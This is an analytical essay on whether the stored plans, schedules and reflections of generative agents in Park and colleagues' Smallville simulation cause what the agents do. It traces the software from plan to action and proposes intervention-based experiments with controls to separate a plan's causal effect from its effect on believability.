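# Plans, schedules and reflections in generative-agent simulations: do they cause what the agents do?

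## Generative agents and the question about their plans

Generative agents are simulated characters whose words and actions come from a language model that draws on stored records of their past, their plans and their conclusions about themselves and others. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) introduced them in *Generative Agents*, where 25 characters lived in a small simulated town, Smallville, for two days of game time. The characters got up, went to work, gossiped about a local election and held a Valentine's Day party. The software also wrote each character a plan for every day. When the researchers withheld the plans and other stored records and interviewed the characters, human judges found the answers less believable.

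The finding by itself doesn't show whether the plans caused what the characters did. They may have, but a written plan can also make a character more convincing without having much to do with why it went to the library at one o'clock.

### The town

Smallville looks like a simple video game in the style of The Sims. Small two-dimensional figures walk between a cafe, a bar, a park, a school, a college dorm, houses and shops. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each character, covering job, relationships and a few dispositions. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people. He lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. He thinks his neighbor Sam Moore is a kind man, and he likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as one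 of John's initial memories.

From then on, the characters mostly act without human input. At each time step, the software writes an English sentence describing what a character is doing, such as "Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the cafe, is checking her emails", and turns it into movement on the map and a few emoji above the character's head. Characters who come near each other may start talking. A user can intervene by changing the state of an object, such as setting Isabella's stove to "burning", or by addressing a character as its "inner voice", which makes the character more likely to treat the words as an order.

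In the episode most people remember, the researchers gave Isabella the initial intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at the cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on February 14. Nobody had scripted the invitations, but she invited friends and customers as she ran into them. She spent the previous afternoon decorating, and some of those she invited came.

### What the language model supplies and what it lacks

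Game designers have usually written this sort of behavior by hand, as something like a flow chart of conditions and responses, so the character can do only what its author foresaw. Earlier researchers also tried more ambitious designs that included planning. Soar, a framework for modeling the mind in software, gave simulated fighter pilots and video-game opponents short-term and long-term memory and a cycle of perceiving, planning and acting. According to Park and colleagues, these systems were limited because someone still had to write every procedure the character could carry out.

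A language model removes much of that labor. It is a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue any text it is given, called the prompt. Because the training text is full of people doing ordinary things, the model can describe a sensible morning for a pharmacist without anyone writing rules for pharmacists. Park and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI was offering its stronger model, GPT-4, to outside developers by invitation only. They expected newer models to make the characters more expressive, but they expected the basic design of memory, planning and reflection to stay much the same.

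The model has no memory of the character's life so far. Each request starts from the prompt, so the prompt has to include whatever Isabella ought to remember. Two days of experience would not fit into a prompt for GPT-3.5, and the researchers add that the complete record can also distract the model. Summaries were a poor substitute. When Isabella was asked what she was passionate about and given a summary of all her experiences, she talked about collaborations and cleanliness in a cafe. When the program instead selected the records relevant to the question, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as the party.

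So the researchers kept the records outside the model, in a database they call the *memory stream*, and had the program choose a few of them for each prompt. The memory stream is a list of time-stamped texts. The simplest entries are *observations*, which record what a character has just done or perceived, such as that the refrigerator is empty or that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test.

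A *plan* is a stored text describing what the character will do, where, when and for how long. In one entry, Klaus Mueller, a student, reads and takes notes for a research paper at the desk in his dorm room for 180 minutes from 9 a.m. A *schedule* is the day's plan broken into timed entries, which in Smallville get as short as 5 to 15 minutes. Park and colleagues use Klaus's lunch to show why the characters need plans. Given only his background and the time of day, the model's output had him eating lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1 p.m. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but Park and colleagues write that "Optimizing for believability in the moment sacrifices believability over time." With a plan, Klaus ate once, went to the library to work on his paper and later took a walk.

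The example of Klaus eating lunch twice is a good one, but it proves a bit less than it seems to. The prompt lacked both a plan for the afternoon and any record of the first lunch. A stored observation that Klaus had just eaten might have prevented the second lunch just as well as a plan.

The remaining kind of record is the *reflection*, a general conclusion that the model draws from a character's records and that the program stores as a new record. For example, suppose Klaus is asked to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with. Working from observations alone, he names Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor he often passes but hardly knows. When his memory stream also contains the conclusions that he is passionate about research and that Maria shares this interest, he names Maria.

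### Believability

*Believability* here means how convincingly an agent behaves like the character it portrays, according to a judge. The term comes from animation, film, drama and fiction, and has little to do with accuracy or trustworthiness. In the 1990s the Oz Project, a group at Carnegie Mellon University under Joseph Bates, set out to build interactive computer characters with the personality of good film characters. In his doctoral thesis there, *Believable Agents*, Loyall (1997) counts a character as believable if it lets the audience suspend disbelief and convincingly portrays the personality they have come to expect.

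Characters don't have to be realistic for an audience to accept them. Loyall cites two of Disney's early animators, Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, who thought that accurately drawn deer would have ruined *Bambi*, and that the audience accepted the deer because the studio drew what people imagine a deer looks like. He also mentions the flying carpet in *Aladdin*, which has a definite personality despite having no eyes, limbs or head. The Oz group's own Woggles were ellipsoids with a pair of eyes, and they hopped about, squashing and stretching.

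Mateas (1999), in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, argues that an agent is a success if the audience finds it believable, and that evaluations that leave the audience out make no sense for characters.

One of Loyall's requirements for believable agents, "appearance of goals", bears directly on plans. Characters in the arts appear to have goals, so agents need to appear to have them too, and he thinks that representing goals explicitly in the software is one promising way to achieve this. Loyall intended his own stored goals to drive the agents' behavior, but the requirement concerns only how agents appear, so it doesn't require stored goals to do that.

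Park and colleagues place their work in this tradition and in the related one of building characters for video games. They write that believable agents "present a facade of realism in the way they appear to make decisions". A good facade may be enough for a cartoon or a game, but generative agents have since moved into work that requires more. A Chinese trade-press survey, 虎嗅网's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), describes companies that sell simulated people for product tests and market research, one of which (Simile) is valued at $2 billion, and lists accuracy and validation among the main obstacles. Validation is also a problem in academic research. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026), a simulation of childhood aggression, credits Park and colleagues with believable behavior but says that many studies in the field still rely on surface-level or subjective assessments.

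### Two readings of one finding

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes one component of a system and measures what changes. According to Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), the university's own news account of Smallville, the researchers removed parts of the design to see how much each affected believability. The less access the characters had to their records, the less believable the judges found them.

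One way to read the ablation result is that a plan stored in the morning causes what the character does in the afternoon, and that behavior gets worse without the plan because nothing keeps the day's actions coherent. Some philosophers write as if the agents do work this way. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use the Smallville characters as their central example. They write that "Plans determine how an agent acts" and that the presence of a sentence in an agent's memory "plays a direct causal role in shaping its behavior", though they allow that events during the day can lead to a revised plan. They base these claims on the design of the software, which feeds the stored sentences back to the model, and not on the judges' rankings.

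The other, more deflationary reading is that the plans make the behavior look more plausible, while something else produces it. Suppose John Lin's plan has him at the pharmacy counter at nine, and at nine he is there. A model told only that John keeps a pharmacy and that it was nine on a weekday morning would probably have put him in the same place. His character description would then be a *common cause* of the plan entry and the matching action. The plan could still help in an interview. If John is asked what he will be doing tomorrow at ten, he can use the plan to give a specific answer that fits the rest of his life, and a judge might well prefer that kind of answer.

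Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, defend a general version of this suspicion. They argue that plausible output is not evidence of the reasoning that supposedly produced it, and that language-model agents tend to construct fluent reasons after the fact. They call for tests that change an agent's assumptions and check whether its position changes accordingly. Their position paper is mostly about simulated opinions on public policy, so it supports the deflationary reading of Smallville only by analogy.

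Isabella's party looks like a better case for plans, since her job alone would hardly lead us to expect her to decorate a cafe on the afternoon of February 13. But her initial memories included the intention to hold the party, before the software had written her any plans. That intention could have led to the decorating with or without a schedule in between. Both readings may also be partly right. John's description might determine that he goes to work, while his schedule determines when he takes a break, in which case plans would cause some behaviors and not others.

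Park and colleagues list among their contributions two evaluations that "establish causal effects of the importance of components of the architecture". Read narrowly, the claim seems fair for the ablation, because the researchers varied what the characters could draw on and the judges' rankings changed. But this is an effect on believability, as their abstract also puts it. Concluding that the plan made John open the shop takes a further step, because the judges ranked the characters' answers and did not observe what caused their actions.

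"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" is far more cautious about agency than about causation. It explains in a footnote that talk of agents doing things or going places is shorthand, compares the agents' behaviors to those of animated Disney characters, and states that these behaviors "do not imply genuine agency". The footnote is consistent with the causal claim. A stored plan could cause everything a simulated character does without being an intention, just as the paper roll in a player piano causes every note without the piano intending to play a waltz.

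Still, anyone who credits these agents with intentions needs the plans to affect what the agents do. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), by the same two philosophers as *AI Wellbeing*, holds that stored sentences count as an agent's beliefs and desires because of the roles the software gives them. On that view, a plan that made no difference to the agent's actions would be hard to count as an intention. Even the more tentative *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) lists flexible planning among the properties that make language-model agents "more robustly agentic" than many older systems, a point that is much weaker if the plans don't influence action.

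## How plans, schedules and reflections reach an agent's actions

The claim that plans cause what generative agents do rests mostly on how the software works. Eddy Lin, the pharmacist's 19-year-old son, is the easiest character to follow from plan to action, because Park and colleagues print the prompts for several moments of one of his days. The program reads Eddy's schedule to determine his next action, and it may also copy the text of his plan into a prompt. The plan has far more control over what he does through the schedule than through the prompt.

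### Writing the day

On Wednesday, February 13, the program sends the model a prompt with Eddy's name, age and traits (friendly, outgoing, hospitable), a paragraph about his life and a short account of his Tuesday. According to the paragraph, he is working on a composition for a college class and wants to spend more hours on it in the coming days. The prompt ends with "Here is Eddy's plan today in broad strokes: 1)", and the model continues from there.

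The model's continuation divides the day into five to eight chunks. Eddy gets up at 8, goes to classes at 10, works on his composition from 1 to 5 p.m., has dinner at 5:30, and finishes his school assignments before going to bed by 11. The program saves this list in the memory stream and has the model break it down, first into hours and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. In the hourly plan, Eddy starts composing at 1 by brainstorming and begins the hour from 4 to 5 with a break. In the most detailed plan, he has a light snack at 4:00, takes a short walk around his workspace at 4:05 and tidies up at 4:50. Park and colleagues wanted this much detail because an artist who sits painting for four hours without moving would be unrealistic and dull to watch.

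Writing the whole day at once also stops Klaus from eating lunch repeatedly. When the model writes the 1 p.m. entry, the noon lunch is already in the text, so the model is unlikely to list three lunches in a row. The program then doesn't need to prompt the model at 12:30 for what Klaus should do.

An agent could also avoid repeating activities without a day plan. *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, a 2024 paper, describes an agent that repeatedly evaluates its current state and picks activities to satisfy its desires, and reports that the agent's days are coherent. Such an agent would presumably skip the second lunch because the first had changed its state. So a sensible sequence of activities doesn't by itself show that a day plan produced it.

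The paragraph about Eddy's life comes from his memory stream. Feng, Feng and Qin (2023), in *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, list the three searches used to produce it, which look for a character's core characteristics, current daily occupation and feelings about recent progress in life. They say the original paper gives no details about how the program produces the account of the previous day, and they assume that it searches for that day's plan. The printed example is consistent with this assumption, since Eddy's Tuesday appears as a numbered list with times, like a plan in the past tense. If they are right, Wednesday's plan is partly modeled on Tuesday's, which might explain why two days are similar.

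Eddy's description may cause both his plan and his composing, much as John's may cause both his plan and his opening of the pharmacy. The composition is already in the description before the plan is written, and the program also puts the description into later prompts, including those about where Eddy should go and whether he should react to somebody. The description doesn't explain a walk at exactly 4:05 as easily.

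### From the schedule to the map

At 4:05, the schedule has Eddy taking a short walk around his workspace. To turn this into movement, the program gives the model a list of the places Eddy knows and prompts it to choose one that suits the walk, adding that he should preferably stay where he is. The model picks the Lin family's house. The program then prompts it to choose a part of the house, and it picks the garden. Ordinary path-finding code moves Eddy there.

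At this stage, the model still chooses how Eddy carries out the walk, but not whether he has another snack instead. An *enforced plan* is one that the surrounding program reads to determine the agent's next action. Smallville's schedules are enforced plans, at least until something interrupts them, and some agents built for practical tasks have enforced plans too.

The paper is a little ambiguous about this. Park and colleagues also write that storing plans in the memory stream lets an agent consider them alongside observations and reflections when deciding how to behave, which suggests that the model reconsiders the plan each time. The released code is clearer: when an action's time is up, the planning module looks up the current schedule entry, has the model break it down further if necessary, and takes the next action's description and duration directly from the result. The model then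 helps choose a location.

Measurements of the running software fit this picture. In *AI Metropolis*, Xie, Kang and colleagues (2024) wanted to make such simulations faster, so they recorded every request the original code made to the language model over 40 simulated days. Each time step covers ten seconds, which gives 8,640 steps a day for each character, or 216,000 turns for all 25. The recordings contain about 56,700 model calls per day on average. Even if no turn had more than one call, nearly three quarters had none. Between 6 and 7 a.m., when the characters are mostly going through their morning routines, there were about 800 calls for 9,000 turns.

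These numbers rule out some descriptions of how the agents work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as deciding what to do next at every ten-second step, based on the character's description, retrieved memories and current observations. If that passage is meant to describe the original software, it greatly overstates how often the model makes decisions and understates how much the plan matters.

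But the call counts can't show where the next action comes from. A ten-minute walk needs no new decision for sixty steps, whether a schedule or a spur-of-the-moment choice started it. To find the source of an action, one has to read the code or see what happens when someone changes it.

In *Affordable Generative Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed how plans are broken down into steps, having noticed that the characters repeatedly used model calls to break down nearly the same plans. Their version stores each breakdown and reuses it when a new plan is close enough in meaning and the necessary objects are available. For example, Klaus's plan to wake up and complete his morning routine matched an earlier one about waking up and getting ready for the day, so the program had him stretch, wash, brush his teeth and leave for the library without using the model to work out the steps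 again.

In a three-character town, this change alone cut the text the model processed to about 40% of the original amount. Yu and colleagues then combined it with a more efficient way of handling conversations and had GPT-4 rate how human the activities looked on a five-point scale. The average was 3.21, against 3.13 for the original software. The ratings are a rough measure, but the experiment shows that a plan and a stored breakdown are enough to run a character's routine, without the model having to generate the steps for brushing teeth again every morning.

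### When something interrupts

At 4:56 that afternoon, John Lin is home early from work and sees Eddy taking a short walk. (Eddy is scheduled to tidy up from 4:50, so this is presumably a second walk or an example from another run.) The program sends the model John's description, the time, what he has just seen and a summary of his relevant memories, which are that Eddy is his son, has been working on a composition and likes to walk around the garden when he is thinking about music. The prompt ends with the question of whether John should react and, if so, how.

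The model outputs a suggestion that John ask Eddy about the composition. The program then rewrites John's plan from that moment onward and generates the conversation. Park's (2024) lecture slides, *Architecting Generative Agents*, describe this as characters deciding whether they need to react and "edit their schedules".

What I would expect to find in John's prompt, and don't, is John's plan.

The prompt gives John's current status, but the two searches behind the memory summary concern his relationship with Eddy and what Eddy is doing. John's plans for the rest of the afternoon are included only if one of those searches happens to retrieve them. The model can therefore interrupt John's plan even when the prompt doesn't describe it. If he had been about to make dinner, nothing in the procedure guarantees that the model would compare making dinner with having the conversation.

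Other simulations handle interruptions differently. In *GATSim* (2025), which simulates city travel, the program retrieves the day's initial plan and all its revisions before an agent reacts. The agent can then change part of the plan, such as by leaving later or taking another route. *CitySim* (2025) schedules work and sleep first but leaves leisure time blank, and the model compares several activities to fill each blank when it arrives. In *From Narrative to Action* (2025), how strictly agents keep to their daily plans depends on their occupation. Designers choose how strictly agents follow their plans, so a result from Smallville may not hold for a simulation with looser plans.

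Rewriting the plan also makes it easy to overstate how faithfully the characters follow it. After the conversation, the program goes back to copying John's actions from his schedule, but the schedule is now a new one. His actions therefore nearly always match the latest version. It would be more informative to measure how much of the morning's schedule was still in place at bedtime.

It is hard to say how often reactions override the original schedule. Park and colleagues describe agents choosing whether to continue or react at every time step, but the call counts show that the model can't be making this choice every ten seconds for every character. Xie and colleagues don't report how many calls led to a reaction, but their recordings include each prompt and response, so someone could count those calls.

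Indirect signs suggest that a plan's influence depends on how much company a character has. The hour from noon to 1 p.m. had about 5,000 model calls, over six times as many as the quiet morning hour, which Xie and colleagues attribute to long conversations. Yu and colleagues found that their changes saved less in the full town, where the cost was 42.7% of the original, than in the three-character one, where it was 31.1%. They explain that characters in the larger town meet more often, and that a conversation leads a character to adjust its plan. The morning's plan may therefore have much less influence on a sociable character's evening than on a solitary character's.

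### Which records reach a prompt

Eddy's plan is also a record in his memory stream. When the program gathers records for a prompt about a conversation or a reaction, it chooses from the whole stream and may leave the plan out. If the plan is included, it is an *advisory plan*, meaning a plan in the model's prompt that the model may follow or ignore.

The program gives each record three scores:

- *Recency* is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the record.
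- *Importance* is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the program creates the record. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
- *Relevance* measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. The program converts both texts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers representing meaning, and calculates their cosine similarity, which is higher the more nearly the two lists point in the same direction.

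It then rescales each kind of score so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Each record's total is the sum of its three rescaled values, since Park and colleagues give them equal weight. The records with the highest totals go into the prompt until it is full.

The program rescales recency so that the most recently used record always gets a 1 and the one unused the longest always gets a 0. This stretches the differences between records, even though the decay itself is gradual, leaving a record with 89% of its initial value after a day and 79% after two. Each retrieval also resets a record's recency, which gives records already in use an advantage.

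In this invented example, Maria invites Eddy at 5 p.m. to hear a band at the pub that evening. To keep the arithmetic short, Eddy has only three records and the prompt has room for two. Each cell gives the original value and then the rescaled one.

| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: Maria told Eddy about a band she likes (last retrieved 20 hours ago) | 0.905 → 0.34 | 4 → 0.20 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.54 |
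| Reflection: Eddy loves discovering new music (30 hours ago) | 0.860 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.60 → 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Plan: finish school assignments this evening (2 hours ago) | 0.990 → 1.00 | 3 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

The plan is the most recent record but ranks last, because homework is mundane and has little to do with bands. The model therefore gets two records that favor going out and none that favors staying in. This ranking depends heavily on the plan's wording. If the plan had been to skip the pub and finish the assignments, its similarity might also have been 0.80, which would have put it first with a total of 2.00.

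Eddy's schedule still contains the assignments, whatever happens to the plan's text. If the model's output has him carry on as before, he will do his homework at the scheduled time, even though no prompt about the invitation mentioned homework. If he accepts, the program will write a new schedule, even though the old one played no part in the model's decision. In both cases the advisory plan had no influence, although the enforced plan was in place.

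Real prompts have room for more records than the example does. Yu and colleagues put the number retrieved for a conversation in the original software at 30 to 45, so an evening plan is more likely to be included. But Park and colleagues list failures to retrieve the relevant memories among the most common errors. The interviews behind their believability rankings also depended on retrieval, since a schedule entry can't affect an agent's answer unless its text is in the prompt.

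### How reflections are made and used

The program doesn't read reflections to find a character's next action, so they can influence behavior only by appearing in prompts. The program generates a character's reflections when the importance scores of the character's latest events add up to more than 150. That takes about 75 events with a score of 2, or 19 with a score of 8. The characters reflected two or three times a day.

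The program gives the model the character's 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that could be answered from them. For Klaus, one question is what topic he is passionate about. The program uses each question to search the memory stream, then asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of its supporting records. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, supported by records 1, 2, 8 and 15. The program stores this insight as a new record with pointers to those four.

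Later searches can retrieve earlier reflections, so the model can base new reflections on old ones. Park and colleagues describe the result as a tree, with observations as the leaves and increasingly abstract statements higher up. Readers can use a reflection's pointers to the records it cites to check whether the evidence supports it. The pointers are weaker evidence of how the model arrived at the reflection, since the model may cite suitable records for something it would have written anyway.

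The reflection about gentrification could keep Klaus at his desk most directly through the next morning's planning prompt. The reflection would appear in the summary of who Klaus is, the model would write a plan with three hours of reading and note-taking, and the program would carry out the resulting schedule. The reflection may also come up sooner, in a conversation or a reaction. Each path depends on the program retrieving the reflection and the model using it, so a reflection is less tightly linked to action than a schedule entry is. The Smallville run also lasted only two days, so the first day's reflections could shape a new plan on only one morning.

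### How much the design settles

The programmers built the schedule so that actions depend on it. If someone changed Eddy's 4:05 entry from a walk to piano practice, the program would direct him to practice the piano at 4:05, unless a reaction changed his plan first. This follows from the program's design, so no panel of judges is needed to establish it. It also rules out the most extreme deflationary reading, in which the schedule merely accompanies behavior that the model produces independently.

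Eddy might have done the same thing if he had never had a schedule. Yu and colleagues ran the three-character town repeatedly and counted the different types of activity. After many runs, the characters stopped producing new types, and what they did stayed close to their profiles. Klaus's profile in that town already says that he eats lunch at Hobbs Cafe, which is also where he eats at noon in the plan that Park and colleagues use to show why planning is essential. His schedule may well send him to the cafe, but the model would probably have sent him there without one.

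Yu and colleagues got more variety by adding randomly chosen memories to the prompts. One such memory was that a toilet was idle. The model generated the thought that Isabella would like to clean it, and she added cleaning it to her plan for the day, to be done before her guests arrived for the Valentine's Day party. Nobody would have predicted this from her profile, so it is a more promising example than Klaus's lunch of a plan making a difference. But the memory alone might have led her to clean the toilet, without any plan.

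## What would show that a plan causes an action

To test whether Isabella's plan led her to clean the toilet, someone could delete the cleaning from the plan, leave her memory of the idle toilet in place and run the day again. If she cleaned it anyway, the plan entry made no difference. They could learn more by replacing the cleaning with another chore, such as watering the plants, and seeing whether she did that instead.

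### Changing the plan and holding the rest fixed

The philosopher James Woodward holds that one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. Most of the difficulty is in defining "the right way", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates with a barometer. The reading drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both, so turning the needle by hand won't cause a storm. But if an experimenter sets the needle every morning to match the air pressure, storms will still follow low readings, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the needle causes them.

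Woodward therefore calls a change an *intervention* only if it meets certain conditions. Applied to plans, they require that the experimenter alone determine the plan's content, overriding whatever normally produces it. The experimenter's choice also can't depend on anything else that affects the action. Swapping the pharmacist's plan only on days when the pharmacy is closed would break this rule.

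The change must also affect the action only through the plan. A Smallville user who announced the new plan as a character's "inner voice" would break this condition, because the character might obey the voice whatever the plan contained. Finally, the other influences on the action must stay the same, except those that the new plan changes. For the pharmacist, the other influences include his character description, his memories, the time of day and who is in the shop.

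The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(counter | plan = park) is the probability that the pharmacist is at his counter on mornings when the software wrote him a plan to go to the park. P(counter | do(plan = park)) is the probability that he is there when an experimenter sets his plan to go to the park, regardless of what the software would have written.

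The two probabilities can be very different. The software may have written the park plan because the pharmacy was closed, and a closed pharmacy would keep him away from the counter whatever plan he had. Only the probability with "do" in it measures the plan's effect.

### Why a matching plan proves little

A character description can cause both a plan and the matching action, just as air pressure causes both a barometer reading and a storm. This is especially likely because the same model writes the plan and helps choose the action.

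Suppose, for illustration, that the description leads the model to write "at the counter at 10" in the plan on 95% of mornings. Suppose also that the model, prompted separately at 10 without the plan, puts the pharmacist at the counter on 95% of mornings. Plan and action will then agree on 90.5% of mornings (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), even though neither influences the other.

Plans and actions can vary together even if the plans don't cause the actions. Suppose a town's pharmacist plans to go to the pharmacy, its teacher plans to go to the school, and both follow their plans. The plans would predict everyone's location very well even if the program never used them, because the characters have different descriptions, which can influence both their plans and their actions. Comparing different days for one character removes that difference, but yesterday's events could still affect both today's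 plan and today's actions.

Agreement between plan and action is better evidence when the plan contains something arbitrary, such as the exact time of Eddy's walk. If the agent's actions often contradict the plan, the plan can't be controlling them very closely.

### The pharmacist's plan, removed and swapped

The *presence effect* of a plan is the difference in an agent's behavior between having the plan and having none, which an experimenter measures by removing the plan. The *content effect* is the difference in behavior between having one plan and having another with different content, which the experimenter measures by swapping them.

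A hypothetical town has two versions, one in which plans determine what the characters do and one in which plans barely matter. In both, a pharmacist has a plan to be at his counter at 10 a.m. The numbers below are invented probabilities that he is there at that time.

| | His own plan (counter) | No plan | Swapped plan (park) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans govern actions | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Plans barely matter | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

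Removing the plan lowers the probability by 0.10 in both towns, so this experiment doesn't distinguish them. In the town where plans govern actions, a pharmacist without a plan relies on his description instead, which also says that he runs a pharmacy. In the town where plans barely matter, he was already relying mostly on his description, and the plan only made his behavior a little more regular.

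Swapping the plan distinguishes the two cases, because it lowers the probability by 0.85 in the first town and by 0.15 in the second. Removing the plan shows what the model does without instructions, which for a pharmacist on a weekday morning is nearly what the plan specified.

The experimenter should also record where the pharmacist goes. If he is missing from his counter, he may be at the park, as planned, or he may be wandering because the new text disrupted the model's output. Only his going to the park is good evidence that the plan's content guided him. Testing several swaps would give stronger evidence. If he goes to the park, the library or the cafe depending on which one is in his plan, disruption is no longer a plausible explanation.

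Philosophers of biology have a related idea, *causal specificity*. Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* illustrates it with a light dimmer, which gives finer control over a room's brightness than an on-off switch does. Weber adopts a measure from Griffiths and colleagues' *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015), the amount of information, in bits, that setting the cause provides about the effect. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If an experimenter tosses a coin to choose between the counter plan and the park plan, the choice provides about 0.62 bits in the first town about whether the pharmacist is at his counter, and about 0.04 bits in the second.

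The measure depends on which alternative plans the experimenter considers and how likely each one is. A badly chosen alternative can make a plan appear to have no effect. Moving the pharmacist from the counter to the stockroom may go undetected if the experiment records only which building he is in. Sending him to the moon might fail because the model doesn't follow such an implausible plan. Weber advises biologists to consider only changes that could arise naturally and that leave the rest of the organism working normally. For the pharmacist, that would mean plans the model could plausibly have written for him on another day.

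*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) shows why implausible swaps are a problem, although the experiment changed steps in a model's reasoning, not stored plans. Khanzadeh replaced an early step with its opposite, for instance by denying that humans cause climate change, and had the model continue. In about 77% of 30 cases, the final answer stayed essentially the same. Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is largely for show, but also reports that the model often corrected the contradiction in later steps. A model that corrects a planted error has read and rejected it, which is different from never using that text. Similarly, a simulated pharmacist that rejects an absurd plan might still follow a sensible one.

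### Controls for a good test

Adding, removing or replacing a plan changes more than the instructions. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, point out that two prompts, one with a plan and one without, also differ in length, in the position of everything after the plan and in the structure of the conversation. Any of these could affect a language model's output. They recommend filler text, shuffled plans and paraphrases to isolate the content. A good test of a generative agent's plan would need those and two further precautions:

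- Text of equal length should take the plan's place when the experimenter removes it. If a paragraph about the history of the pharmacy brings the probability back up from 0.85 to 0.95, the plan's instructions weren't responsible for the difference.
- A shuffled plan should contain the same entries with their times mixed up. This checks whether the pharmacist follows the schedule or whether seeing the word "pharmacy" in the prompt is enough to send him there.
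- A paraphrase should give the same instructions in other words and lead to the same action. If it doesn't, a swap may also be changing behavior through its wording. The risk is real in Smallville's design, where the wording of Eddy's homework plan could decide whether it reached a prompt at all.
- Every version should start from the same saved state of the simulation, and the experimenter should run each one many times. Two separate runs of a town can diverge over a chance meeting at breakfast, long before anyone looks at the plan.
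- The outcome should be what the agent does. Smallville's ablation used interview answers, and a character can recite a plan it would never have carried out.

The number of runs matters most when the plan is removed. With 20 runs of each version, we would expect the pharmacist to be at his counter about 19 times with his plan and 17 times without it, a difference that could easily be chance. By a standard calculation, we would need about 140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small. After the swap, we would expect him to be at the counter about twice in 20 runs in one town and 16 times in the other.

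A change in a model's internal states doesn't show that its action changed, because the change may be too small to alter the model's choice or may concern something else. Mehta and Datta compared a model's internal states just before each action, with and without an earlier exchange in which it had written a plan. They discarded the actions the model produced without the plan, so we can't tell from their measurements whether those actions were different.

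They also found a problem that would affect any long simulation. After a model has written a plan, its later reasoning often repeats parts of it, so deleting the original leaves copies behind. A generative agent could also create a copy by telling a neighbor about its plans, since the conversation then goes into its memory stream. The simplest remedy is to save the state right after the software writes the plan and change the plan in that saved state, before the agent has acted on it or talked about it.

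The experimenter also has to decide what counts as part of the plan's effect. If a new plan sends the pharmacist out at 9 and he meets a friend who keeps him away until 10, his absence is part of the plan's *total* effect. To measure only the *direct* effect of the plan's text on his choice at 10, the experimenter would have to give him the same memories and surroundings under the old and new plans. Either measurement can be useful, but a test of whether the model follows the plan in its prompt needs the direct one.

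### What removal can and cannot show

Neuroscientists have long dealt with the limits of removal, because much of what they know about the parts of the brain comes from seeing what goes wrong when one is damaged. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the method on a chip that engineers already understand completely, the one used in an early Atari game console. They simulated the chip, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked each time whether it could still start up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

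Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. But some transistors stopped only one game when disabled, so a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, and one game happened to need an operation that the others didn't. The transistor was necessary for starting that game, but nobody could have worked out what it did from the failure.

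Plans are easier to misread in this way than transistors, because a plan's text describes its apparent function. If an agent performs worse without its plan, the plan may have helped in a more general way than by directing the actions it lists, such as by reinforcing the character's personality.

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, describe a similar distinction. An *instructive* brain area supplies information that a task uses, while a *permissive* one only keeps other areas working. In one songbird study they discuss, switching off a forebrain region disrupted the bird's behavior by upsetting the activity of another area. The behavior recovered once that area adjusted, which showed that the region was permissive. They argue that brief silencing alone can't distinguish the two roles. To tell them apart in their own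 experiments on mouse vision, they had to silence an area briefly, then for whole sessions over several days, and then briefly again.

A plan with a presence effect but no content effect would be permissive in roughly this sense. Researchers can test for this much more easily in generative agents than in birds, because they can rewrite a plan in a few seconds but cannot yet make a comparable change to a bird's forebrain.

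Removing one part of a system can also disturb the parts that remain. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* describes how a brain injury disrupts connected regions that look intact, an effect called diaschisis. A similar thing happens in a memory stream, because the program scores records relative to one another. In the earlier example of Eddy's invitation to the pub, deleting his homework plan would change the other two records' totals from 1.54 and 1.33 to 2.00 and 1.00. In a longer list, the deletion could bring a different record into the prompt. An experimenter can avoid this by replacing the plan's text after the program has chosen the records.

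The opposite mistake is to conclude that a part does nothing because removing it changes nothing. *Methods matter* gives the example of two brain areas that can each produce quick eye movements in animals. Destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. Similarly, if a plan and a memory of having eaten can each prevent Klaus's second lunch, removing only one will have no effect. A researcher who tests them separately could conclude that neither matters.

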